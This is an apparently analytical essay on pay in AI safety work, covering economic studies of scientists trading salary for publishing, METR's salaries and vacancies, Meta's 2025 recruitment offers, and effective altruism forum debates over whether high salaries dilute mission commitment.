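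Bonuses seem riskier than salary for research. Crowding out is most plausible for interesting tasks, and research is interesting to the people who choose it. A bonus for publishing papers could also draw effort away from checking them, as in Ghatak's model. Rwanda's bonus did improve teaching, but it rewarded several parts of the job that inspectors could observe. A safety nonprofit would struggle to measure research in a similar way.

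Nobody in these field experiments lost a high salary after getting used to it. Indonesia's raise was permanent, but in Deci's experiment and in Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 model, the harm appeared when the reward stopped. A nonprofit that depends on grants may have to cut pay when a funder leaves, and a researcher who would once have been content with $150,000 might not accept it after earning more.

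## How do researchers weigh pay against mission?

Economists have studied how much salary scientists will give up for the freedom to publish their work. Scientists make this choice between pay and the nature of their work often enough for economists to estimate the amount. However, wanting to publish isn't the same as having a mission, since a biologist may want to publish to advance knowledge or to help her get her next job.

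### What scientists pay to publish

Some companies let their scientists publish, and others keep results secret. Comparing the salaries of people in the two kinds of job seems an obvious way to find out what publishing is worth to them. It can give the wrong answer, because the ablest scientists can get both higher pay and more freedom. Here is an invented example:

| | Offer with publishing | Offer without publishing | Job taken |
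|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger biologist | $120,000 | $150,000 | With publishing |
| Weaker biologist | $72,000 | $90,000 | Without publishing |

Suppose two biologists would each have to give up 20 per cent of their pay to publish. Only the one with better offers does so, and that job still pays a third more than the other biologist's. An economist who saw only the jobs they took might conclude that publishing costs scientists nothing.

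In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern asked postdoctoral biologists about all the job offers they had received, including those they turned down. He compared offers made to the same person so that differences in ability between people could not distort the result. Williams (2015) uses the study in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes, to teach compensating differentials, the differences in pay that make up for better or worse features of a job.

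Jobs that allowed publishing paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less. More science-oriented jobs still paid less when Stern left out the academic offers, so the pay gap between universities and companies doesn't fully explain the discount. But the discount appeared only when he compared offers to the same person. Comparing average pay at safety nonprofits and frontier labs would have the same flaw as comparing offers to different biologists, because the two groups of researchers may differ in ability.

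The discount is a market price, and individual scientists may value publishing at much more or much less. If a job that allows publishing pays $30,000 a year less than one that forbids it, a biologist who values publishing at $80,000 a year takes the first job and is $50,000 better off, while one who values it at $5,000 takes the second. The discount reflects the preferences of scientists who are nearly indifferent between the two jobs, so a nonprofit that relied on it would misjudge both its keenest recruits and those it could never attract.

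Companies can also gain from letting scientists publish, for example through closer contact with universities. If they pass some of that gain on as higher salaries, the discount understates what scientists give up. The study also covered a fairly small number of biologists more than twenty years ago.

### Scientists vary in what they would give up

Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 science and engineering PhD students. Those who preferred a career in industry cared less about independence, publishing, recognition by other scientists and basic research, and more about salary and access to resources. One would expect this if pay affects who chooses which employer. However, the students were describing jobs they didn't yet have, and some may have adjusted their tastes to the careers they thought they could get.

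Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence* examines how much extra a job would have to pay before a scientist would give up publishing. People who cared more about publishing wanted a bigger premium, and people who cared more about money accepted a smaller one. Those who saw papers mainly as a way to get better jobs would give them up for less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. A higher salary makes up for much of the lost career benefit, but for little of the lost chance to contribute to knowledge.

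The same distinction probably applies in AI safety. Someone who joins a nonprofit to build a reputation may leave once a lab offers more money or a better-known name. A researcher who wants to reduce the risk from AI would need a different reason to move, such as a good case that she could reduce it more from inside the lab.

Sauermann and Roach also found that more able and better-trained scientists asked for a larger premium to give up publishing. They may care more about science, or they may expect to write better papers and so have more to lose. If they care more, the finding offers weak support for Dal Bó and colleagues' case in which people with better outside options are also more motivated. The support is weak because a taste for publishing differs from concern about a particular problem.

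Some evidence links these tastes to better work. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance* matched a survey of PhD scientists and engineers in industry with their publications and patents. People motivated by intellectual challenge, independence and contribution to society produced more novel and influential patents. Writing papers with academics explained part of the link between these motives and influence, but none of the link with novelty. These findings are correlational, and the measure combines the desire for independence with the desire to contribute to society, which could lead a safety researcher to different choices.

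Vanessa Burbano, a management researcher, tested the effect of an employer's social commitments more directly. In field experiments on two online job platforms, published in 2016, she told randomly chosen workers about the employer's charitable activities before they said what pay they would accept. These workers asked for less than those who weren't told, and on one platform the best performers lowered their asking pay the most. But the jobs were short, so the workers gave up only small sums. The employer's charitable activities were also separate from the work itself, whereas a safety researcher's work is supposed to serve the mission.

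### What AI researchers earn

The sums are much larger in AI. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each in 2014, when Google bought the company. The best-paid AI specialists earned as much as $500,000 by 2017, and packages for top software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is an average cost and the others are for people near the top.

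Pay comparisons between labs and nonprofits are often misleading because they mix base salary with shares. Base salary is a fixed amount of cash. Shares may be worth several times as much, but their value changes, employees usually have to stay for several years to receive all of them, and those at private companies may have few chances to sell.

Most safety nonprofits pay less than the labs, but the best-paying ones now offer base salaries close to the labs' own. METR's *Careers* page describes its salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". METR's *Member of Technical Staff*, an advertisement for a general research post, gives a range of $286,000 to $503,000. In another advertisement, METR offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 and says it would consider paying exceptional researchers much more.

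METR is a nonprofit, so it has no shares to offer. Suppose METR and a lab both advertise a salary of $450,000, but the lab would also give a researcher shares worth $1 million a year. Choosing METR would cost her up to $1 million a year. She might value the shares at less than that because their price could fall or she might not be able to sell them, but few people would value them at nothing.

Press reports in October 2026, based on company accounts, put average compensation at OpenAI's UK company at £2.3 million per employee. Accounts normally include shares given to staff in staff costs, so most of this sum is probably not salary. A few very large awards could also raise the average far above what a typical employee receives. Comparing the £2.3 million with METR's $503,000 as if both were salaries would therefore be misleading.

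Pay has risen outside America and Britain too. According to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026), companies in Israel offer sought-after AI researchers 50,000 to 90,000 shekels a month, plus share options. Developers working on generative AI there averaged about 46,800 shekels a month in the first half of 2025, although that figure covers a wider range of jobs.

Globes also reports that researchers often choose an employer for the problems they would work on, the colleagues they would learn from and the computing power they could use. A lab can usually offer all three, with much more computing power than a nonprofit. So a researcher who takes a pay cut to join a lab may have reasons unrelated to reducing risk.

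### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to catch up with the leading labs by hiring their researchers. It paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Neuron Makers' *The Frontier · 2025*, part of an online history of AI, lists offers that journalists reported, including packages of more than $100 million for top researchers, one of about $300 million over four years, and one of about $1.5 billion that a researcher turned down. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* compares the packages to those of professional athletes.

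These reports describe private negotiations, and some of the people involved disputed them. Much of the money came as shares spread over several years, so a "$100 million offer" rarely meant $100 million in cash up front. Still, even a tenth of the reported sums would be far more than any safety nonprofit pays.

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast interview that none of the company's best people had accepted Meta's offers. Within weeks, several OpenAI researchers left for Meta. Altman then told staff in a memo that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and predicted that Meta's approach would damage its culture. But OpenAI apparently didn't expect a sense of mission to keep everyone. Its managers told staff that they were reviewing pay, and in August the company gave large special bonuses to many researchers and engineers.

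By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that summer that the company would not match Meta's offers to individuals. Anthropic assigns each employee to a level, and he thought it would be unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Meta had happened to pick that person. He said that many of his staff had turned Meta down, though a chief executive has an incentive to say so. Anthropic's standard pay was also already very generous.

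Some researchers later changed their minds. Press reports identified the researcher who had turned down the $1.5 billion package as Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, though Meta called the description of its offer inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta about two months later. At least two researchers who had left OpenAI for Meta went back to OpenAI after less than a month.

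These people are hard to sort into missionaries and mercenaries. Tulloch may have changed his mind because of the terms, the work or problems at his own company. When he first refused, he already owned part of a valuable start-up, so he was partly choosing between two ways of becoming very rich. The researchers who went back to OpenAI may have missed its mission, disliked Meta or received a better offer.

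### Why staying put proves little

In a 2025 report, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of its recent recruits through their second year, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Anthropic's lead may partly reflect its staff's belief in its mission, as people often assume, but its shares were also rising fast in value. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September, so an employee's shares roughly tripled in value in the months when Meta was making its largest offers.

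Suppose a lab pays a researcher a base salary of $400,000 and grants her $2 million in shares, a quarter of which she receives at the end of each year. At first she earns $900,000 a year. After the first year, the share price triples. Her remaining shares rise in value from $1.5 million to $4.5 million, so she will earn $1.9 million a year if she stays. A rival offering $1 million a year could have hired her when she joined, but can't now, even if she has never cared about the lab's mission.

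SignalFire's figures are consistent with either explanation. They also predate most of Meta's hiring, so they can't show how Anthropic's staff responded to it.

Turning down a much larger offer is better evidence. If the same researcher refused $100 million over four years, or $25 million a year, she would be giving up about $23 million a year, which rising shares can't easily explain. She must be attached to something at her current lab or dislike something about Meta. She may also expect the lab's shares to rise much further, or doubt that she would meet Meta's conditions for the full amount. And a person who already owns $30 million in shares can refuse another $70 million without changing how she lives.

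Anthropic's shares were due to start trading publicly on 19 November 2026, according to that day's issue of Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter (*AI #195*, 2026). Employees usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell freely. Once they can, many will be able to afford to work for a nonprofit, and fewer will need to stay to find out what their shares are worth. Their choices over the next year or two should reveal more about their motives than the 2025 retention figures, although employees with unvested shares will still have a reason to wait.

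### People who chose to work elsewhere

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier describe friends and colleagues leaving universities for what they call the "Silicon Tower". Chandar and Frazier worry that as professors and students move to the labs, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. On this view, a person's knowledge benefits the public more outside a lab, even if the lab would pay them a higher salary.

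Frazier and Chandar acknowledge that staff at the labs use models months ahead of public ones. They cite OpenAI's estimate that, for its median researcher, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. A researcher who cares only about reducing risk might therefore join a lab to understand more and get more done. Two equally committed people could make opposite choices, depending on how much they value independence and how much influence they think they would have inside.

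Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, having lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as AI grew more powerful. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed that refusing would cost him his shares, which he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI said only later that it would not take them. His refusal is stronger evidence of commitment than a questionnaire could give, because the sacrifice was large and he had good reason to think it was real.

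Researchers who gave up a great deal of money for a principle are more likely to publish their stories than people who turned down a lab's offer because they didn't want to move to San Francisco. Public accounts therefore show that some researchers will make that sacrifice, but not how common they are.

People can work at a frontier lab and still worry about AI risk. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter warning that AI might be advancing faster than people could control it, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article about METR. Signing a letter is a much smaller step than resigning, but if even a small share of the signatories would consider working elsewhere, they would outnumber METR's entire staff.

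### Vacancies at METR

METR is the clearest example of a safety nonprofit that has tried to compete on salary. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022, because she thought the field needed an organisation that could assess AI models independently of the companies building them. METR accepts no funding from frontier AI companies or their employees, but the companies do give it computing power and early access to models.

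METR had 35 staff when Business Insider visited its office in July 2026 for an article published that August. Although METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, Barnes said the supply of talent limited its growth. She said she would ideally like the team to be many times larger, and that METR could raise the money. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage restricted how many questions the team could study, and that he would be very happy if the whole field grew tenfold.

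This is good evidence that a high base salary alone doesn't fill every post at a safety nonprofit, but much weaker evidence that pay makes no difference. Barnes was describing METR's recruitment at its existing salaries, and nobody has compared it with recruitment at $300,000 or $1 million.

"Talent, not money" is partly a claim about labour supply elasticity, or how strongly hiring responds to pay. Suppose METR's 35 staff earned an average of $400,000 and it raised everyone's pay by a quarter. The raises would cost $3.5 million a year. At the elasticity of 2.15 that Dal Bó and colleagues found in Mexico, METR could hire about 19 more people. If the elasticity were only 0.2, because very few people can do the work, it could hire fewer than two. Barnes's statement suggests the true figure is nearer the lower end, but it can't be inferred from the study of Mexican community workers or calculated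 from METR's experience.

METR's past job advertisements don't settle the question either. One listed $158,000 to $365,000 for research scientists, and another listed $209,000 to $555,000 for a different job. METR's reputation and the demand for AI researchers also changed over the same period, so even a full record of applications would not isolate the effect of pay.

Such a record would still help to explain what kind of shortage METR has. If hundreds of people apply and almost none pass its tests, it needs more people with the right skills, and higher pay would help only if it drew them from other work. If many pass but then choose a lab, METR's lack of equity probably matters. It is also possible that plenty of good people would accept, but METR can't assess, train and manage them fast enough. Its hiring can involve several tests and interviews and a work trial of about two days, all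 of which take time from researchers who are already busy.

The case is also weak evidence about dilution, since a published salary range doesn't show why anyone applied. Many of METR's researchers had worked in AI safety for years before they joined, which suggests that high pay hasn't filled its staff with people new to the cause. But other safety organisations may have lost some of these researchers to METR.

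Evaluators also lack resources other than staff. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes Barnes as saying that METR and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" compared with the scale and pace of AI development. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that soaring computing costs are also putting pressure on them. If METR solved its hiring problem, money could become the limit again, because more researchers would need more computing power to run their tests.

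Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that METR pays similar salaries to AI companies but doesn't offer shares. He suggested that more company employees might join if there were a clear system of regulation. Congress was considering a bill that would require large AI developers to have outside safety audits, and METR might carry out some of them. In Besley and Ghatak's terms, legal backing would make success more valuable to a motivated researcher, because her findings would be harder for a company to ignore. Legal backing would also make METR more prestigious, so it could attract ambitious people as well as committed ones.

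## What do people in AI safety argue about generous pay?

Most of the argument about pay in AI safety took place in blog posts and their comments in 2021 and 2022, when donors sympathetic to effective altruism had more money than they could easily spend. "High pay" then often meant about $150,000 a year. Pay at the frontier labs has since risen enormously. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives ballpark figures of $50,000 for a postdoc, $1 million for most researchers at those labs and more than $30 million for the best paid. More recent posts mostly repeat the older arguments.

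### Thirty per cent below industry

One round of the dispute began with a job advertisement, *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (Oliver Habryka, 2021), which offered recruits 30 per cent less than they could earn in industry. Lightcone runs LessWrong, a website that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. Salaries would start at about $150,000, and someone who could earn $450,000 elsewhere would get $315,000. Lightcone kept the policy. In a later fundraising appeal, it reported a median salary of about $160,000 and said its chief technology officer earned about $300,000, down from more than $400,000 before he joined.

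A defender of paying AI safety researchers less than their usual rate compared the work to planting a hedge. If you and your neighbour both want a hedge between your gardens, and he is a landscaper who charges $100 an hour, it seems fair to pay him less than that because he will enjoy the hedge too. A critic replied that if the hedge benefits many other people, the landscaper shouldn't bear so much of the cost, and everyone who wants it should chip in to hire someone at the full rate. Reducing the risk from AI is closer to the critic's example, since nearly all the benefit goes to people other than the researcher.

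Other commenters defended the salary discount as a way to keep out people who only wanted the money. One critic called this a "hazing ritual", and distinguished a charity that can't afford to pay more from one that could but wants proof of loyalty. Another pointed out that paying believers less gives people a reason to hide their beliefs. In reply, someone noted that most charities choose how tight their budgets are, and that GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, could double its salaries by giving away less.

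### Does accepting less pay show shared values?

James Ozden makes the fullest case against high pay in *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations* (June 2022). He had earned about £800 a month for two and a half years as a climate and animal-rights campaigner, but he didn't want other people to live on that and thought everyone should earn enough to support their family. He was worried about nonprofits regularly paying more than $150,000, or more than 120 per cent of the market rate.

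He starts from the idea that people with strong altruistic motives would be happy with a moderate salary, because they care mostly about the good they can do. If an organisation raises its pay, its typical applicant will therefore tend to be less altruistic than before.

The main reply was that people who accept lower pay don't necessarily share an organisation's values, since many in the wider charity world would take a modest salary without agreeing with effective altruists about which problems matter most. Ozden doubted that such people would apply to work on something as unusual as AI safety when they could earn a similar salary working on climate change. The commenter who had raised the point said that quite a few applicants did have only a shallow understanding of the movement's ideas.

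The same commenter cited research led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola, which found a correlation of about 0.24 in the general population between willingness to help distant strangers and interest in the most effective ways of helping. At that size, either trait accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Another commenter replied that the correlation is respectable for personality research, and that the team's questionnaire design made the true figure hard to know. Ozden said he had moved towards his critic's view, since accepting less money is probably better evidence of generosity than of a concern with effectiveness.

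Committed people may also need the money. One commenter knew effective altruists who supported children, ageing parents, a disabled spouse or a spouse whose visa didn't allow work. In a discussion of *Remuneration in effective altruism*, someone who described themselves as basically dedicated to maximising their impact said they might still choose a different job if paid far less than $150,000. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* says most experienced recruits will accept less for a mission but "at a certain point, they tap out".

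Ozden agreed that people with dependants should earn more. Another commenter objected that employers generally can't legally set pay based on family circumstances. If that is right, an organisation that wants to hire parents has to offer everyone in the role a salary a parent could accept.

An invented example shows how much these objections matter. Suppose 50 of 100 qualified candidates share an organisation's values, and it offers a salary well below what they could earn elsewhere. Sixty per cent of those who share its values accept, and the rest decline because they have mortgages or families. Forty per cent of the others also accept, because they come from charities that pay even less. The organisation is left with 30 candidates who share its values and 20 who don't. The low salary has raised the proportion who share its values from 50 to 60 per cent, but the organisation has lost 20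 of the people it most wanted.

A candidate's willingness to accept lower pay may still be useful evidence of motivation, alongside other evidence. One commenter argued that it becomes more useful as effective altruism becomes better known, because anyone can learn to talk like an effective altruist in an interview, but accepting a lower salary has a real cost.

The field experiments test only part of Ozden's premise. In Mexico, higher pay didn't reduce applicants' average motivation on the main questionnaire, but in Uganda, the highest advertised earnings attracted women who were less prosocial. Both experiments measured general concern for others, not whether applicants agreed with the employer about what to work on, which is what Ozden and his critics mostly disagreed about.

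### Do shared values lead to better choices?

Ozden argued that almost everyone in a small organisation makes choices that affect its direction. A researcher often decides which questions to study, and one who doesn't share the organisation's values may choose the most intellectually stimulating questions over the ones that matter most. This can happen without any manager approving a bad decision, because the less useful project can still be good research.

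He also thought a few people could spoil an organisation's culture. He had seen two people who didn't share a group's values seriously disrupt the work of ten others and almost drive out some of the best staff. That is one person's account of one conflict, and such conflicts also happen between people who all care deeply about the cause.

One commenter thought Ozden was asking for too much agreement. The commenter argued that a good researcher can learn an organisation's priorities and apply them without believing in them, and that an office manager doesn't need to share them at all. This is more convincing for the office manager. Much of a researcher's work involves deciding what to do when an experiment gives an odd result or a project stops looking useful, and a written list of priorities won't cover those decisions.

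A more serious objection is that committed people also make bad choices. The commenter who cited Caviola's work thought people faking commitment was a smaller problem than people persuading themselves that their own projects were effective. A researcher who has given up $200,000 a year to work on an idea may find it especially hard to admit that the idea has failed. Ozden's argument holds only if shared values improve judgement, and caring about the result doesn't guarantee better judgement.

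The Ugandan experiment comes closest to testing this premise, because its health promoters chose, with little supervision, which households to visit. Those told the highest earnings figure when they were recruited didn't follow BRAC's priorities. In Rwanda, however, teachers' generosity hardly predicted how much their pupils learned. Neither experiment involved people choosing what to research.

### Would the change spread through hiring?

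Ozden's other example was an operations manager who helps choose new staff. People tend to hire others like themselves, so a manager with weaker altruistic motives may hire more people with weaker motives. Ozden feared that such people could eventually become the majority.

Whether that happens depends on how strongly people favour applicants like themselves. Suppose committed staff choose a committed applicant nine times out of ten, and other staff do so half the time. If everyone is equally likely to do the hiring, an organisation that starts with only committed staff will drift down to about 83 per cent committed and stay there, because even the less committed staff hire some committed people. If the less committed staff choose a committed applicant only one time in 20, the share will fall to a third. Ozden's fear is plausible in the second case, but he gave no evidence about which case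 is more realistic, and none of the field experiments followed recruits until they were hiring others.

Ozden compared effective altruism to a ship. Higher pay might bring in stronger rowers, but they could row it in the wrong direction. He made an exception for people who think AI could cause a catastrophe soon, since they might reasonably accept some loss of shared values for faster progress. Many people in AI safety hold that view, so the exception covers much of the field.

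### Do well-paid posts put committed people off?

Ozden also relayed an argument he credited to Sam Hilton, that a job with a high salary will probably attract a good candidate anyway, so an altruistic person may think she would add little by taking it. A commenter on *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why*, an essay from about the same time, admitted that on seeing a very high salary they sometimes concluded that the employer was sure to find someone, and they preferred the idea of a newer organisation that could pay less.

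Suppose a researcher's work in a post would score 100 on some scale of impact. If the post pays $150,000, the next-best candidate's work would score 60, so she would add 40 by taking it. If it pays $400,000, the next-best candidate's work would score 90, so she would add only 10. If she could add 25 elsewhere, she should take the post at the lower salary but turn it down at the higher one.

If her reasoning is correct, the organisation shouldn't mind much, because it loses only 10 when she goes elsewhere and the field gains 15. The main risk is that she misreads the salary. Another commenter pointed out that a salary may be high because the employer can't find anyone suitable. METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000 and still had vacancies, so a committed researcher who assumed someone else would take the job could easily be wrong.

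The Mexican experiment is some evidence against a large effect of this kind, since the higher wage increased the number of highly motivated applicants. But applicants for a government job in a small town probably didn't compare their own impact with that of whoever would be hired instead. Effective altruists are unusually likely to make that comparison, so the effect could be stronger among them.

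### The case for paying more

*Considerations on Compensation*, posted on LessWrong on 6 October 2021, responded to the argument about Lightcone's salaries. A software engineer who donated mainly to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote the post. The engineer asked who would start working for safety organisations if they paid more.

Some of the people attracted by higher pay would already agree with the mission but support it by donating from a well-paid job. They may want savings in case their plans change, or a house near the office, which is hard to afford around San Francisco on a typical nonprofit salary. They may also worry about their later careers, because several years of building software for a small nonprofit won't impress most technology companies. Suppose an engineer takes a pay cut of $120,000 a year for three years,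 and then earns $50,000 a year less than she otherwise would have for the next ten. The pay cut adds up to $360,000, and the less visible loss afterwards adds up to $500,000.

Many other able engineers have never heard of effective altruism. The engineer thought that if a nonprofit paid as much as Google, people would be surprised enough to discuss it online, and some readers would find they agreed with the nonprofit's aims. The Mexican experiment can't test this idea because the recruiters deliberately left the wage off the advertisement.

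The argument also depends on urgency. The engineer argued that an organisation with plenty of money and little time should prefer having too many good applicants to spending months looking for one. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $1.2 million a year more than it costs. Each month without her loses $100,000, so adding $100,000 to her salary pays for itself in the first year if it fills the post more than a month sooner. The case is much weaker if the organisation must also give its other 20 researchers the same raise, which would cost another $2 million a year. In a 2017 survey of effective altruist leaders, about a third raised this problem when asked how they might spend more money on attracting talent.

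Some commenters thought the engineer had exaggerated the need for higher pay. One had repeatedly turned down Google and Facebook for jobs that paid about half as much, and expected Lightcone to hire easily at its advertised rates. Another noted that an organisation can raise salaries later if it needs to, but can't easily cut them.

A third objected from the other side that the essay ignored the vast majority of engineers, who would do good work for good pay without believing in the mission. The engineer answered that most of these organisations should still hire people who strongly agree with their aims. The essay recommends attracting many more people and then choosing carefully among them, rather than hiring careerists. It admits that some applicants might only pretend to agree, and says there are ways to manage this but doesn't describe any.

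The biggest gap in the case for high pay is that nobody has measured how many more people it would attract to AI safety. Whether a general pay rise is worth the money depends on that number. One participant in a similar debate guessed that doubling salaries would increase the pool of talent by only about 10 per cent, which implies a labour supply elasticity of about 0.1, compared with 2.15 in Mexico. On that guess, an organisation with 100 staff on $150,000 that doubled salaries would end up paying 110 people $300,000 each. Its wage bill would rise from $15 million to $33 million, so each of the ten new people would in effect cost $1.8 million.

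The pool of applicants has grown since 2021. By one estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people would complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, and many of these programmes accepted fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Recruiters have reported dozens of qualified applicants for research posts but often five or fewer for operations, communications and management posts. A nonprofit may therefore have plenty of good applicants for junior research jobs but need to pay more for an experienced manager or senior scientist.

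### Are employers bidding against one another?

*Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid* argues that competition between nonprofits can drive up pay, whatever anyone's motives are. A nonprofit can value a person's work at far more than she could earn on the ordinary job market. If several nonprofits want to hire her, each has a reason to outbid the others, and her pay can rise well above what it would have taken to bring her into the field.

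Suppose someone could earn $100,000 outside the field, and her work would be worth $1 million to one nonprofit and $900,000 to another. If they bid against each other, the second drops out at $900,000 and she joins the first for about that salary. If the nonprofits had agreed to offer $100,000, she might have joined the first anyway, and donors would have saved $800,000. The essay's author worried that such competition would waste money, favour rich organisations over new ones and draw people towards the causes with the richest donors.

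Critics replied that actual salaries were nowhere near those levels and that differences in pay serve a purpose. If both nonprofits in the example paid $100,000, the candidate might choose the second for its nicer office, and $100,000 worth of impact would be lost. Another commenter answered that salary is a poor guide to impact, since a high salary may just mean that an organisation is old, badly managed or good at raising money.

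Ian Liddell Grainger, a recent graduate who defended the essay in the comments, gave the example of an effective altruist office in New York that was offering its manager $85,000 to $100,000, when the typical salary for that job in the city was about $55,000. A critic replied that Google paid its office managers $85,000, and that the movement had been short of operations staff for more than five years. Much of their disagreement comes from using different market rates. A nonprofit's pay will often seem high compared with pay at other charities and usually low compared with pay at technology companies.

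More recent figures also show that pay varies a good deal. In *Ryan Kidd's quick takes*, Ryan Kidd compared salaries across the field when his organisation, the research training programme MATS, was reviewing its pay. He found that staff were highly paid, but that organisations of similar size paid quite different amounts for equivalent roles. He guessed that this was mainly because some had more funding. The differences fit the claim that richer organisations can outbid poorer ones, but they would also fit if each organisation set its salaries without looking at the others.

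The essay suggested that grantmakers or employers could agree on a formula for salaries. A lawyer who had worked on competition law and AI safety warned that such an agreement between employers would very likely be illegal in the United States, regardless of its effect on the market. Capping salaries as a condition of its own grants might be less risky for a funder.

The field experiments provide little evidence about employers bidding against each other for staff, because neither the Mexican nor the Zambian government was hiring mainly from similar employers. In AI safety, the strongest competing offers now come from frontier labs. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was offering senior software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, before any shares. If nonprofits capped pay, they would save money on people choosing between two nonprofits but could lose people choosing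 between a nonprofit and a lab.

### Could a large payroll change the organisation?

Some people worry more about the wage bill than about who applies. When one Effective Altruism Forum user proposed making safety jobs as well paid and prestigious as possible, another replied that a lab with a huge payroll might gradually shift towards work that brought in revenue or pleased investors. Revenue and investment can be steadier than grants, which in this field come mostly from one donor.

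A nonprofit that pays 35 staff $150,000 each spends $5.25 million a year on salaries, so $15 million in reserves would cover almost three years of pay. At $400,000 each, the same reserves would last 13 months. If the nonprofit's main funder left, the director would have much less time to find another and would find it harder to refuse a contract from a frontier lab.

A third participant wondered whether hiring people who cared about money had helped push OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Anthropic, away from safety and towards building more capable models, but admitted to having no data. The cost of computing power seems at least as good an explanation, since a lab needs enormous sums to train its models regardless of what it pays its staff.

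The person who proposed the high salaries said that the danger lay mainly in who founded and led an organisation. They said ambitious people could do useful work under leaders who cared about safety, and their motives wouldn't matter if they solved a well-defined part of the problem. This is reasonable for a mathematical proof, which others can check, but much less reassuring for the judgement that a model is safe to release, because a mistake may not show until later.

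High pay can also protect staff from a loss of funding, because they can save part of their salary. One commenter wanted a higher salary when funding was uncertain, to cover the cost of changing careers if the money ran out. Those savings help the researcher through a bad year but don't add to the organisation's reserves. No field experiment has tested any of this, since the employers were mostly governments, and none of the experiments studied how the wage bill affected the employer's aims.

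### How does high pay look to donors and the public?

*Considerations on Compensation* treats bad publicity as a minor risk. A headline about a charity paying its engineers $500,000 would look bad, but the engineer thought $300,000 would look much the same to most readers. If so, an organisation that already pays $300,000 would risk little extra bad publicity by paying more. The engineer also guessed that most funders in the field wouldn't object to market salaries and might even approve, although some potential donors new to these ideas could be put off.

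Some donors are wary of generous pay. In a discussion of grantmaking, one said that fully competitive pay at a charity made them nervous, though it counted for only about 2 per cent of their decision. They reasoned that someone who could clearly earn more elsewhere was less likely to mislead them about the charity's value. A former member of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, said the center had paid much less than the private sector for essentially that reason.

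Fear of criticism can also make hiring harder. In the same discussion, someone familiar with the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, said it had struggled for years to hire grantmakers, partly because people were so suspicious of self-dealing at nonprofits that it was hard to offer highly competitive salaries. None of the field experiments measured how donors or the public reacted.

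By 2026, critics also had reason to ask where the money for salaries came from. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders had all pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, and that staff could sell up to $6 billion of shares in a single offer. Much of that money could go to nonprofits linked to effective altruism, including some that judge or try to influence Anthropic's work. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* warned that critics could easily portray the recipients as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. METR avoids this problem by refusing donations from lab employees, but refusing them is harder for nonprofits that pay high salaries.

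## Can employers tell committed applicants from careerists?

Much of the dispute over high salaries depends on how well employers can screen for motivation. An organisation that screens well can offer a high salary and still hire mostly committed people. Otherwise, a high salary brings in more people who only appear committed.

Suppose a safety nonprofit attracts 45 able applicants, of whom 30 are committed and 15 are not. It interviews them all about their motives and hires everyone who passes.

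| Interview passes | Committed hires | Uncommitted hires | Committed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of committed, 20% of uncommitted | 27 | 3 | 90% |
| 90% of committed, 80% of uncommitted | 27 | 12 | 69% |

The pool has two committed applicants for every uncommitted one, so if the nonprofit hired at random, 67 per cent of its hires would be committed. An interview that most pretenders can pass barely improves on that. An interview multiplies the two-to-one ratio by the pass rate of committed applicants divided by that of uncommitted ones, which is 4.5 in the top row and about 1.1 in the bottom row. Both interviews pass 90 per cent of committed applicants, so the director can't tell which interview is better by checking how many of them pass. She would need to know how often uncommitted applicants pass, which she rarely finds out.

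### How much weight do people give to motivation?

Even a director who could see motivation perfectly might not give it much weight. Leal (2025) tested this in *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents* at a Canadian university, with 20 people acting as workers and 96 as managers, most of them students. Each worker decided how many of ten tokens to share with someone else, then had a minute to solve ten addition problems. Later the workers did a similar job for a manager. Each problem they solved earned them and the manager ten points each, while each one they skipped earned them 15 points and the manager nothing, so a purely selfish worker would skip them all.

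The managers saw how many tokens each worker had shared and how many problems each had solved, then ranked the workers and put a value on hiring each one. Leal left out 18 managers whose answers barely distinguished between workers. For the rest, one more correct answer was worth about three times as much as one more token shared. The ratio was about eight for managers in STEM (science, engineering and health) faculties. However, men gave more weight to sharing, and on the same estimates the ratio for men in STEM was about three, so the figure of eight mainly applies to women in STEM who had shared little themselves.

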